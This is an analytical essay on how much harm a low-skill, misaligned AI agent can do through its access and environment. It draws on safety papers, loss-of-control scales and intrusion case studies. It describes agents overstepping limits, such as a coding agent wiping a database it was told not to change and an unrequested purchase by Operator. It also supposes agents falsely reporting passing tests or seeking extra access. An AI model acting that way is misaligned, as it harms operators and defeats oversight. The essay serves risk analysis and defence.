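# How much harm a weakly capable but misaligned AI agent can do through its environment

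## Weak agents, misaligned aims and degrees of harm

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, produces text and also takes actions, such as reading files, running commands, sending messages and paying invoices. The harm it can do depends partly on the model's skill and partly on what its operators have connected it to. Developers who test models for dangerous abilities mostly test skill. It is less settled how much the connections matter when skill is low, and this bears directly on whether a model that scores low on these tests is safe to deploy.

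Two copies of the same model, with the same bad aim, can differ in how much harm they can do. Suppose the model has done badly on every test its developer runs for dangerous skills, and can neither break into a computer nor keep up a deception for long. One copy answers questions in a chat window, where the worst it can do is give a bad answer to a reader, who may or may not act on it. The other has the administrator password for a company's computers, because the IT department wanted something to clear out old user accounts. It can delete every account in the company without any skill at breaking in. Both copies have the same test scores, but the second is more dangerous because of its access, which a test of the model alone could not measure.

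### What makes a model an agent

The word "agent" long lacked an agreed meaning. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) complained that every talk at a developer conference held by the AI company Anthropic used the word, but nobody defined it until Anthropic's Hannah Moran offered "models using tools in a loop". Willison later settled on a version that adds "to achieve a goal". The addition is useful here because the goal is the part that can be misaligned.

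Agents work in a simple loop, which Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* illustrates with an agent filing the receipts from a business trip. The model plans the steps, reads the amount off a photograph and submits the expense. The company's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The model does not have the cap, so it asks whether it may fetch the expense policy and then tries again, whereas a chatbot would have stopped after its first answer.

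Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), the tools (such as email or expense software), and the environment (where the agent runs and which files and systems it can reach). The company points out that the same agent poses different stakes on a laptop inside a corporate network than on a personal phone. The two copies above share a model but differ in everything else, including their affordances (the openings through which an agent can act) and their permissions (the authorisations that let it use them). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* adds that developers can decide how much autonomy an agent has, even when its skill and environment are fixed. For example, two agents may have the same skill and the same password, but only one has to wait for a person to approve each deletion.

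### Misaligned, mistaken or misused

"Misaligned" describes what a model tends to do, not how well it can do it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as an AI's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. According to the report, the context determines whether the relevant intentions are those of the developer, the user or society as a whole. Carter Musheno notes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that a misaligned model can be harmless, while an obedient one can be dangerous if someone misuses it.

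*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) divides harms more finely, largely by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, a user instructs the AI to cause harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker uses it to help attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In a mistake, the AI causes harm without knowing it. In the paper's example, an agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.

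Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in a broad sense. It includes cases in which training has left a model with something like an instinctive bias, or with an honest belief that the developer is wrong and some harmful action is good. A model can therefore be misaligned without plotting or hiding anything.

The agent with the administrator password could go wrong in each of these ways, and the company would lose accounts in all three cases. It would be an error if the agent deleted the wrong accounts because two lists of staff had similar names. It would be misuse if a resentful employee told the agent to delete everyone's account. It would be a mundane kind of misalignment if the agent was told to reduce the number of dormant accounts and deleted ones it had good evidence people still used, because the number then fell faster.

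These cases can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, mention a coding agent that wiped an entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The deletion alone does not show whether the agent had lost track of the instruction or overridden it. The researchers also distinguish pure malfunction, in which a system stops working as intended without being misaligned. For example, when users asked older language models what the string "SolidGoldMagikarp" referred to, the models explained the word "distribute", because the string was so rare that they had never learned to use it. Some cases do not fit neatly into one category. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. The user is innocent and the agent may be well aligned,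 but the outsider means harm. Shah and colleagues say that their groups overlap, and give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it.

The distinction still matters, for two reasons. First, the remedies differ, and a remedy for one problem can make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they have far more capable systems in mind than the ones discussed here. Second, misaligned agents with wide access have a short history, so they provide less evidence than the long record of blunders by people and simple software. If a blunder did a certain amount of damage, anyone or anything with the same access could have done as much without skill. This does not prove that a weak agent with a bad aim would find the harmful action.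 However, such an agent might repeat the action or choose a worse moment for it, which someone who made a mistake has no reason to do.

### Weak by which test, and when

A weakly capable model is one that scores below the level at which its developer would consider a skill dangerous, as measured by the developer's own tests. Developers tie their stronger safeguards to these levels, known as capability thresholds. "Weak" is therefore meaningful only relative to a specific test and date.

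"Too weak to be dangerous" describes a quite different agent in late 2026 than it did in 2023, because the whole field is improving. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that coding agents could reliably finish some jobs that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. An agent that was among the best in early 2025 would therefore have looked weak twelve months later. Offensive cyber capabilities are improving even faster. CSIS cites a May 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. If "a few" means four, that is an eightfold increase in a year. Today's small, cheap models outperform the leading models of a few years ago, and companies routinely deploy them as agents.

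A low score also goes out of date. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting) for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and extended it only to immediate successors within four months. Barrett and colleagues (2026), who reviewed the safety case as outsiders, thought even this boundary was too informal in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They noted that planning, creativity and a grasp of what other people believe contribute to deception but also make a better product, so the developer is working to improve the same abilities that would overturn the result.

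AI models have uneven skills, which Bengio and colleagues call "jagged". Leading systems can answer expert science questions but still have trouble counting the objects in a picture. A model may therefore be very bad at sustained concealment but quite competent at routine system administration, which is the only skill the agent with the password needs to do harm.

### How access grows, and how to limit it

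An agent may be able to gain more access than it starts with, which is called privilege escalation. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a standard catalogue of intruders' behaviour, notes that intruders can often enter and explore a network with ordinary access but need higher permissions to carry out their objectives. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the difficulty of determining whether a user named O'Hara could get at file X. One must check whether O'Hara has access to the file, then whether O'Hara can change the rules on who has access, then whether O'Hara can change who may change those rules, and so on. Even a weak agent may be able to escalate through a right it already holds, such as an administrator's right to grant rights, because this takes almost no skill. Escalating through a software flaw usually takes more. The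 models that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 were highly capable, and they exploited a previously unknown flaw, by OpenAI's account as CSIS relays it.

Least privilege is the standard precaution. In Saltzer and Schroeder's classic statement of it, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason for the rule was that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error", and they compared it to the military's "need-to-know". In their airline example, a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent can also print the passenger list for his own flights. A reservation agent who cannot print the list cannot leak it, whether he is dishonest or careless. Applying the rule doesn't require judging anyone's character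 or talent, so it carries over easily to AI. Stix and colleagues argue that an AI system should have the minimum permissions its task needs. By that standard, the agent that clears out old accounts should be able to disable dormant accounts and do nothing else. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with less access is less useful, and they expect commercial pressure to weaken the restrictions over time.

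### Degrees of harm

Harm runs from a nuisance to the end of the species, and an argument that holds at one end of that range may fail at the other. Stix and colleagues have proposed a scale for loss of control over AI. They went through 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. They then placed these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the damage). The result is a scale of three degrees:

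- **Deviation** covers events that do some harm but are fairly easy to contain. The wiped database belongs here. So does a purchase that OpenAI's agent Operator made without consent, after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, such as an AI system that escalates a military conflict into mutual bombing.
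- **Strict loss of control** is maximal and permanent, the extinction of humanity being the main example.

The Apollo group draws the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in losses. They took the figure from a 2011 US risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. None of their 12 scenarios fell below this line. They conclude that deviation is not loss of control proper, and that no AI incident up to the time they wrote had gone beyond deviation.

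The scale is useful but rough. Its middle degree runs from $1.4 billion to about $550 trillion, the cost Stix and colleagues assign to extinction, a range of nearly 400,000 to one. A more serious problem is that the scale uses a single estimate of economic cost for both severity and persistence, so it has no proper place for a failure that costs billions but ends within a day. Stix and colleagues list such mismatched cases among their open questions. These cases may matter most for weak agents, since an agent with wide reach and little skill could plausibly cause one very costly failure and then be unable to resist being switched off.

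Shah and colleagues described severe harm as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and left the exact threshold to society. Barrett and colleagues replied that nobody can review a safety claim without knowing what harm is supposed to be prevented. They proposed a threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties, arising from a single incident, and based it on two precedents. New York's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI, uses death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A British government scale for security risks puts severe harm at 101 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties, or economic damage in the billions of pounds. The reviewers' threshold is their own judgement and Google DeepMind has not adopted it, but it is definite enough to check cases against. Its financial figure is close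 to the $1.4 billion threshold, but it also counts deaths and injuries, and it applies whether or not the damage was hard to stop.

Whether an agent's low skill protects anyone may depend on the degree of harm. A deviation seems to need little more than access and a bad or careless action. Severe harm in one incident needs access to something that a great many people depend on. Bounded loss of control, in the full sense of damage that people struggle to halt, seems to need either an agent that can keep going against opposition or surroundings in which stopping anything is slow. Strict loss of control has no precedent to reason from. An agent could therefore be too weak to cause extinction and still be dangerous because it can cause a deviation.

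## How capability, affordances and permissions together set what an agent can do

The word "affordance" comes from the study of vision. The psychologist James Gibson, who had coined it some years earlier, defined the affordances of an environment in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book, as what it offers an animal, "either for good or ill". An affordance depends on both the thing and the animal. A flat, rigid ledge at an adult's knee height affords sitting to the adult but can be an obstacle to a child. The affordance exists whether or not the animal notices or needs it, so a postbox affords posting letters even to someone who has none to post.

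Both points carry over to AI agents. A command line offers nothing to a model that cannot write a command. A password left in a shared folder is an affordance for every agent able to read the folder, even if no one has noticed it yet. Gibson also observed that a rigid staff "affords leverage", and that a chimpanzee behind bars can use a stick to rake in a banana beyond its reach. An agent's surroundings can likewise increase the effect of an action that takes little skill, and the agent's leverage is how much they increase it.

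### Ability in general and ability on the spot

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) borrows the distinction between general and specific abilities from the philosophy of action. In its example, if somebody takes Jian's bat away, Jian keeps the general ability to hit a home run but loses the specific ability to hit one on the next pitch. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues) draws a similar distinction for AI systems and adds a category.

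"A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing" defines a system's absolute capabilities as everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do with the affordances it has now. A chatbot whose files sit in cold storage has the absolute capability to converse, but it has no contextual capabilities until someone loads it. Reachable capabilities include the contextual ones, plus whatever the system could do after using its current affordances to obtain more. For example, adding two six-digit numbers is a reachable capability for a model that cannot do the sum itself but can browse to a calculator. Capabilities are distinct from propensities, which are what a system tends to do. GPT-3.5, for instance, was able to write offensive text but usually refused.

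Taken literally, the definition of absolute capability is too broad. One hypothetical affordance is a button that shuts down a power grid, and almost any model can press a button, so almost every model would be absolutely capable of almost anything. "Capability" is most useful in the narrower sense that developers' tests measure, which is how much a model can do by its own skill when testers give it a fair chance and a reasonable set of tools. A low score therefore holds only for the tools the testers supplied.

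Some writers use these terms differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, classes an agent's components and design as affordances, and executing code or altering permissions as capabilities. By that usage, the agent with the administrator password from the earlier example has a dangerous capability, while by Sharkey's it has ordinary skill and a dangerous affordance. Anyone who reads "low capability" in a safety document therefore needs to know which usage its writers had in mind.

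### What an agent may do, and where

Stix and colleagues adopted Sharkey's notion of affordances and added permissions, meaning an AI system's authorisations to exercise its capabilities through its affordances. An agent may be able to open a social media site and read the posts but lack permission to publish. Or it may have permission to publish but be unable to do so until someone gives it access to the site.

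When an agent is misaligned, a permission enforced by software is a more reliable limit than one written in its instructions. If the site's software rejects posts from the agent's account, the agent can't publish whatever the model is inclined to do, whereas an instruction not to publish works only as long as the model follows it. The coding agent that wiped a production database had been told to change nothing, but its connection to the database let it make any change. OpenAI had trained its agent Operator to ask users before irreversible steps such as purchases, but Operator made its unrequested purchase anyway. Instructions and trained habits act on the model's propensity, which is what has gone wrong in a misaligned model.

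A deployment context combines the job an AI system does with the place where it does it. A system that transliterates archive documents for an army and one that works inside a targeting system share a military environment, but only the second is in what Stix and colleagues call a high-stakes context. They use the term where people can reasonably expect a malfunction to have severe effects, and where complexity or lack of time makes the malfunction likely to cascade before anyone can respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself. They would rule out some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

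### Hard cases

A highly skilled model with no tools may still be unsafe if it can talk to people, even though it cannot run anything it writes. Talking to someone is itself an affordance, and Gibson thought other people offered the richest affordances of all. If a user pastes the model's code into a terminal, the model temporarily gains a tool, so whether it lacks tools in practice depends partly on what its users do.

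An environment that grants broad permissions can make up for an agent's lack of skill, but only if the agent has enough skill to use them. An agent that cannot work out which command deletes an account will not delete any, however broad its permissions. Ordinary administrative tools require little skill, because their makers designed them for ordinary staff to use easily.

A model that can ask a person for more access may be able to do little now and a great deal later, depending on who answers. Stix and colleagues advise operators to plan for highly advanced future systems that manipulate poorly informed users into granting affordances and permissions. A weak agent may not have to manipulate anyone. "I need write access to finish this" is a normal message for an agent to send, and someone who approves thirty such requests a day may well approve another. The agent's access then depends on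 the approver's habits, which a test of the model cannot measure. An agent that manages cloud accounts and credentials may not need an approver, since it can raise its own privileges.

In practice, more capable agents tend to have more access. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* argues that people use more capable AIs more heavily and give them greater affordances, because wide access is useful only when the AI can make use of it. This is probably true on average, but operators grant access according to how well an agent does its job, so a model that does its job well can get broad access even if it scores low on tests of dangerous skills. Redwood Research also argues that taking over the world would require a very capable AI even if its developer were reckless. That seems right even for an AI with broad access to one company's systems.

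### How surroundings substitute for skill

The plainest substitute for capability is authority that someone has already granted. Breaking into a system is hard because its owners try to keep strangers out, but an authorised agent already has access. Intruders have often begun with one ordinary login and had to work to gain administrator's rights, which an agent may be given from the start. An authorised agent may not need to be good at hiding either, because, as Stix and colleagues point out, an agent with permission to execute arbitrary code on a machine can do so without its overseer's knowledge.

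Information in the prompt or in memory can stand in for knowledge the model lacks. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a model with no offensive cyber skill may gain some when its system prompt contains documentation for the relevant software, because language models can learn from text in their prompts. They count the prompt as part of the AI system, so they would say the system itself has become more capable. For a developer who tested the model alone, the documentation is part of the environment, and the test result does not cover it. Mundane information may matter more often than technical documentation. For example, a note naming the server that holds the payroll spares an agent from exploring the network to find it, which a weak model would probably do badly.

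Wide distribution multiplies the effect of a single change. If thousands of computers fetch the same file every night, anyone who edits that file changes all of them, and needs no skill to spread the change. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused damage in a similar way in 2024. Sharkey and colleagues treat a system's distribution, meaning how many people it interacts with and how far others have built it into their own systems, as an affordance in its own right. They want an audit before each stage of a release because a sudden increase in distribution suddenly increases what the system can do.

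Many of the skills that developers test for, such as sustained deception and resistance to shutdown, matter because people would otherwise notice the harm and stop it. An agent does not need these skills when its action cannot be undone, because a cleared payment or a sent email is complete before anyone looks. Whether an action can be undone depends partly on the agent's environment. Deleting a database may put a small company out of business, but is only a nuisance if there is a good backup.

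An agent can bring about actions it lacks permission to take when people who have that permission act on what it tells them. Suppose an agent that cannot release software falsely reports that all the tests have passed, and an engineer believes the report and releases the software. The agent only had to write one false sentence. People are also the most common safeguard, and Redwood Research notes that they usually check an AI's output where a mistake would be very damaging. The engineer who is an affordance when she trusts the report can become a barrier by reading the test log.

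An agent that rarely succeeds at something harmful can still do it if it tries often enough. A model that succeeds once in ten thousand tries will look incapable in any test of ordinary size, but in a busy deployment it may make that many tries within weeks. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models. When they took only each model's single most likely answer, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. One harmless answer is therefore weak evidence that 10,000 answers to the same request would all be harmless. These were written answers to openly harmful requests, graded by another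 model, and an agent's actions may follow a different pattern.

### The arithmetic of many attempts

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something seriously harmful in any one session, and that sessions are independent. A company whose 200 employees each start five sessions a day runs 20,000 sessions in twenty working days. The expected number of harmful events is 20,000 × 1/10,000 = 2. The chance of no harmful events is 0.9999^20,000, or about 13.5%, so the chance of at least one is about 86%.

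With a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, the average is one harmful output a day. The chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%, because some days have two or three and others have none. Angell and colleagues, who give this example, treat the two figures as roughly equal, which is accurate only when both are small.

A test is unlikely to catch a failure this rare. A developer who ran 1,000 sessions would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes the same problem with evaluations in general, since test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries while deployed models answer billions a day.

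Sessions also differ in how likely they are to go wrong, so Jones and colleagues give each query its own probability of failure and multiply together the chances that each one goes well. These differences may be large, since Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a given average probability, the chance of at least one failure is lowest when every session is equally likely to fail. If two of the 20,000 sessions were certain to go wrong and the rest were safe, the average would still be 1 in 10,000, but the chance of at least one failure would be 100%.

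The expected loss also depends on how much damage each failure can do. Suppose the agent can issue refunds and can do at most $500 of damage in a session. If both expected events cause the maximum damage, they cost $1,000, or five cents a session, which most businesses would accept. Suppose the same model, no more skilled or inclined to misbehave, instead has authority over payments to suppliers, where the worst-case harm is $5 million. On the same assumption, the expected loss is $10 million, or $500 a session.

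Improving the model would bring the second agent's expected loss down to the first agent's only if the developer cut the failure rate to 1 in 100 million. Confirming that rate by direct testing would take around 300 million sessions. The operator can achieve the same reduction in expected loss by capping payments at $500. The cap stops the agent from paying large invoices, but anyone can check that it is in place.

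### Copies that fail together

The 86% depends on sessions failing independently, which is doubtful because all 20,000 run on copies of one model. Whatever sets off one copy, such as a particular date, an unfamiliar document format or a web page that all of them read, may set off the others. In the extreme case, there is a single 1 in 10,000 chance that such a trigger turns up, and if it does, every session goes wrong.

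| | Sessions fail independently | One trigger affects every session |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of events | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one event | about 86% | 0.01% |
| Average number of events, if any occur | 2.3 | 20,000 |
| Average loss in that case, at $500 an event | about $1,150 | $10 million |
| Average loss in that case, at $5 million an event | about $11.6 million | $100 billion |

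Both columns have the same expected number of events, so an operator who looks only at averages will miss the difference. Independent failures cause steady losses that a company can budget for and learn from. With a shared trigger, the agent's record looks excellent for a long time before a loss that in the worst case reaches $100 billion, a hundred times the amount Barrett and colleagues proposed as a mark of severe harm.

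Real deployments fall between the two columns. The best measurements come from forecasting, where errors are common enough to count. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten honest copies of one model, trading in a simulated market, had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. The group was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% for a single copy working alone. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. The usual formula for the effective number of independent forecasters is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation between their errors. However many copies are added, the result stays below 1/ρ, so with ρ at 0.68, a thousand copies would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent forecasters.

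Buying models from several suppliers reduces shared errors less than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, perhaps because all three companies train on much the same internet data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among larger models and among models from the same company. Small, weak models may therefore share fewer mistakes with other companies' models, but copies of the same model will still share theirs.

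It is debatable how much of this is real dependence. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two unconnected models will look linked if both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, so the size of the effect depends on how one defines independence. This is a fair criticism of claims about why models agree, but it matters less to an operator adding up losses, because a situation that is hard for every copy still produces all the damage at once. A bigger gap in the evidence is that wrong forecasts are common and seriously harmful actions are rare, so the correlations between forecasting errors may not carry over unchanged to harmful actions.

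Correlation also weakens the obvious remedy of having a second model check the first. A checker that misses one bad action in a hundred, independently of the agent's own faults, reduces two expected events to 0.02. If the checker is a copy with the same blind spot, the number may stay at two. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recalls Knight and Leveson's classic software engineering finding that programs written independently to one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. The paper also cites recent work by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve AI models, in which a majority vote among five models' programs achieved less than half of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers may overstate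 how diverse a set of models is.

### When the world supplies nearly everything

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Secrecy would fail because any inventive science student could work out the method. Banning the materials would mean banning glass, metal or electricity. Bostrom expects that many cities would be destroyed, some by people who only wanted to see what would happen.

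In the extreme case of leverage, a person would need only a motive and an afternoon to destroy a city, because the physical world would supply the energy and ordinary shops the parts. Testing people's skill would not help predict who could do it, since everyone could.

Bostrom expects disaster for the same reason that a small chance of harm per session adds up over many sessions, except that he counts people. Any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, from hatred, extortion, delusion or curiosity, so a large population is likely to include some who do. Civilisation could end if hundreds of people each destroyed a city, even if none of them could end it alone. Bostrom argues that the danger arises when moderate harm is extremely easy or extreme harm is moderately easy. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most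 cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a biological agent in a year that kills billions, civilisation would probably not last long, because a single success would be enough to end it.

One objection is that we do not live in that world, and Bostrom agrees that we were lucky nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make. The economist Robin Hanson went further in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had heard many people warn that small groups can do more and more damage through means such as guns, germs, hacking and financial crashes, but had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for any of them. He also worried that extreme cases make bad policy. The post quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked for a strong trend in the damage small actors can do, found none, and noted that the heavier weapons need large support teams.

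Hanson's demand for data is reasonable, and it counts against jumping from easy nukes to the claim that a weak AI agent could end civilisation. Sandberg's remark about support teams is less reassuring for agents. A commenter under Hanson's post replied that thieves do not pay for the teams that built what they steal. An agent with live access is in a similar position, because other people have already built the payment system or update channel and keep it running. A worldwide average is also a poor guide to particular places, some of which people have deliberately set up so that one small action has a large effect.

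In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) concludes that whether a simple recipe for ruin exists depends on accidents of the surroundings as well as on the laws of physics and a civilisation's level of technology. His example is a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains under a thin inert coating. Ordinary fires would not burn there, and its inhabitants might never have seen one, but a little oxygen and an intense spark could set the sands alight, and the fire would feed itself by breaking down the carbon dioxide. The same spark on an ordinary beach would go out. Similarly, an agent's command to delete every account would be a catastrophe for a company without working backups, but would only lose a morning for a company that could restore the accounts. The operator can find out which applies by checking the backups before connecting the agent.

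## Intrusions that began with little access

Official inquiries into computer break-ins record both the access the intruders started with and the damage they did, so they give some idea of how much the environment contributed. Three American cases have unusually full public records. In 2013, intruders stole the card details of millions of shoppers from the retailer Target. In 2021, a break-in led Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the East Coast, to shut down for days. In 2021 and 2022, a loose group of hackers called Lapsus$, some of them teenagers, attacked dozens of well-known companies and government agencies.

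### Target, 2013

The people who broke into Target began with a login that belonged to Fazio Mechanical Services, a small refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania. Fazio had remote access to Target's network for billing, submitting contracts and managing projects. According to *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a Senate Commerce Committee staff report based on press accounts and expert analyses, the intruders stole the login at least two months before the main theft by sending Fazio infected emails. Fazio's anti-malware program was a free version meant for home users, and it did not check for threats in real time.

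A billing login should not give access to the tills, and when the staff wrote their report, nobody had publicly explained how this one did. A former member of Target's security team thought the company had probably not sealed off its supplier portal from the rest of the network. The intruders got in on 12 November, and by 30 November they had installed a card-stealing program on most of the tills. They had adapted the program from one sold on criminal forums for about $2,000. Target's security software sent urgent alerts when they installed a second program to send the stolen data out of the network. The security team did not respond, and had not let the software delete such programs automatically.

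The intruders took the details of 40 million credit and debit cards, and personal details, such as names and addresses, of up to 70 million customers. *The Target Data Breach* (Weiss and Miller, 2014), a Congressional Research Service report, gives the same figures. The committee's upper estimate of 110 million customers is the sum of the two, so it is right only if nobody was in both groups.

A second step at login, such as a code sent to the contractor's phone, is an ordinary measure that might have stopped the intruders. A former vendor manager said Target rarely required one from low-level contractors. The committee's staff thought that this step, stronger internal barriers or a response to the alerts could each have disrupted the attack. They analysed the case as a "kill chain", a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin in which a defender can stop an intruder by breaking any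 one step. The theft therefore depended on Target's poorly divided network and its security team's failure to act on alarms, as well as on the contractor's login. Target had these weaknesses even though it had passed an audit of its payment-card security that September.

### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

The intruders at Colonial Pipeline started with one employee's username and password. Carmakal's *Prepared Statement* (2021) to a House committee dates the earliest sign of them to 29 April 2021, when they logged in through an old remote-access profile that did not require a one-time code. Carmakal's firm, Mandiant, was investigating the attack for Colonial. The company's chief executive, Joseph Blount, said the password was complicated, but TechTarget's *Mandiant Compromised Colonial Pipeline password was reused* reports testimony that it had also been used on another website.

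A criminal service called DarkSide supplied the ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The intruders copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours and locked the company's business computers. On 7 May a control-room supervisor shut the pipeline down as a precaution, because nobody could tell how far the intruders had got. The attack mattered to people outside the company because the pipeline, which runs for more than 5,500 miles, carries about 100 million gallons of fuel a day, some 45% of what the East Coast uses, according to *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), the record of a June 2021 hearing of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Mandiant had found no evidence by the time of the hearing that the intruders ever reached the systems that control the pipeline, but Blount told the senators that even a 1% chance that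 they had would have justified the shutdown.

The pipeline stayed shut from Friday until the following Wednesday. Staff ran small sections by hand, but judged that repairing the computers would be quicker than getting the whole system running that way. Many of the staff who had once run it manually had retired. Drivers bought fuel in a panic, some filling rubbish bags with petrol, and by one senator's count nearly 16,000 filling stations ran dry. Colonial paid a ransom of 75 bitcoins, then worth $4.4 million. The Department of Justice seized 63.7 of them a month later, when they were worth about $2.3 million.

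Most of the public harm came from the company's own response, which was reasonable given what it knew. The intruders prompted that response without any skill at running pipelines, by making the company unsure whether its controls were safe. An AI agent that behaved strangely near an important system could have the same effect, even if it did not know what the system did.

The login again lacked a second step. Colonial normally required one for remote access, but the old profile, which nobody was supposed to be using, did not. The company's penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, had missed the profile. Blount doubted that a government security review, which the company had put off, would have found it either. Judging an agent by its access is therefore difficult in practice, because a list of permissions leaves out the ones the operator has forgotten.

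### Lapsus$, 2021 and 2022

Lapsus$ usually started with no access and got it from other people. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The Board, a US government panel with members from industry, found that the group had 8 to 10 known members, mostly in Britain and Brazil. Lapsus$ and similar groups bought working logins from criminal brokers, talked support staff into resetting passwords, and paid employees to let them in. Lapsus$ offered as much as $20,000 a week for help from inside telephone companies, because controlling a victim's phone number let it receive the login codes that many firms send by text message.

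A large market in stolen access already existed. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a low-skill attack costing a few thousand dollars could work even against well-defended organisations. Outsourcing firms were useful to intruders because a single firm might have access to many clients. In January 2022 an intruder took over the computer of a support contractor at one such firm. The contractor had access to the internal tools of a client, a service provider whose own customers were the real targets. Once inside a network, intruders used the company's own documents and help-desk systems to learn their way around.

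The Board lists thefts of source code, extortion attempts and the harassment of investigators and their families. In the most serious case, attackers disabled the website and several internal systems of a government agency outside the United States and deleted the country's entire database of COVID-19 vaccinations. These entries are less certain than Target's figures because the list mixes public reports, authorised disclosures and the attackers' own claims, and the Board did not try to determine which group carried out each attack. It is also unclear whether the extortion earned much. The FBI had found no evidence that anyone paid Lapsus$ a ransom, but other experts told the Board that some victims had.

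Stronger logins gave the best protection. Organisations that used an app or a physical token to log in were especially resilient, while codes sent by text message or phone call were a weak point. Extra protections stopped Lapsus$ when it targeted the phone accounts of FBI and Defense Department staff. Well-defended organisations also noticed odd account activity quickly and had rehearsed their response. At least one theft failed because the attackers boasted in public while still copying the data, and the victim cut them off.

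### The confused deputy

In each of these cases the intruders did damage with authority that belonged to somebody else. Computer scientists call one important version of this the confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates it with a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record statistics about its own use. The same directory held the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging notes, the compiler used its permission to write there and replaced the billing records with the notes.

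The user had no right to touch the billing file but did not break into anything. Hardy explains that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when Tymshare added the permission. From then on the compiler held authority from both the company and whoever was running it, and could not indicate which authority it was using for a given task. Hardy therefore calls it a confused deputy, a program that someone else leads into using its legitimate authority for their own purposes.

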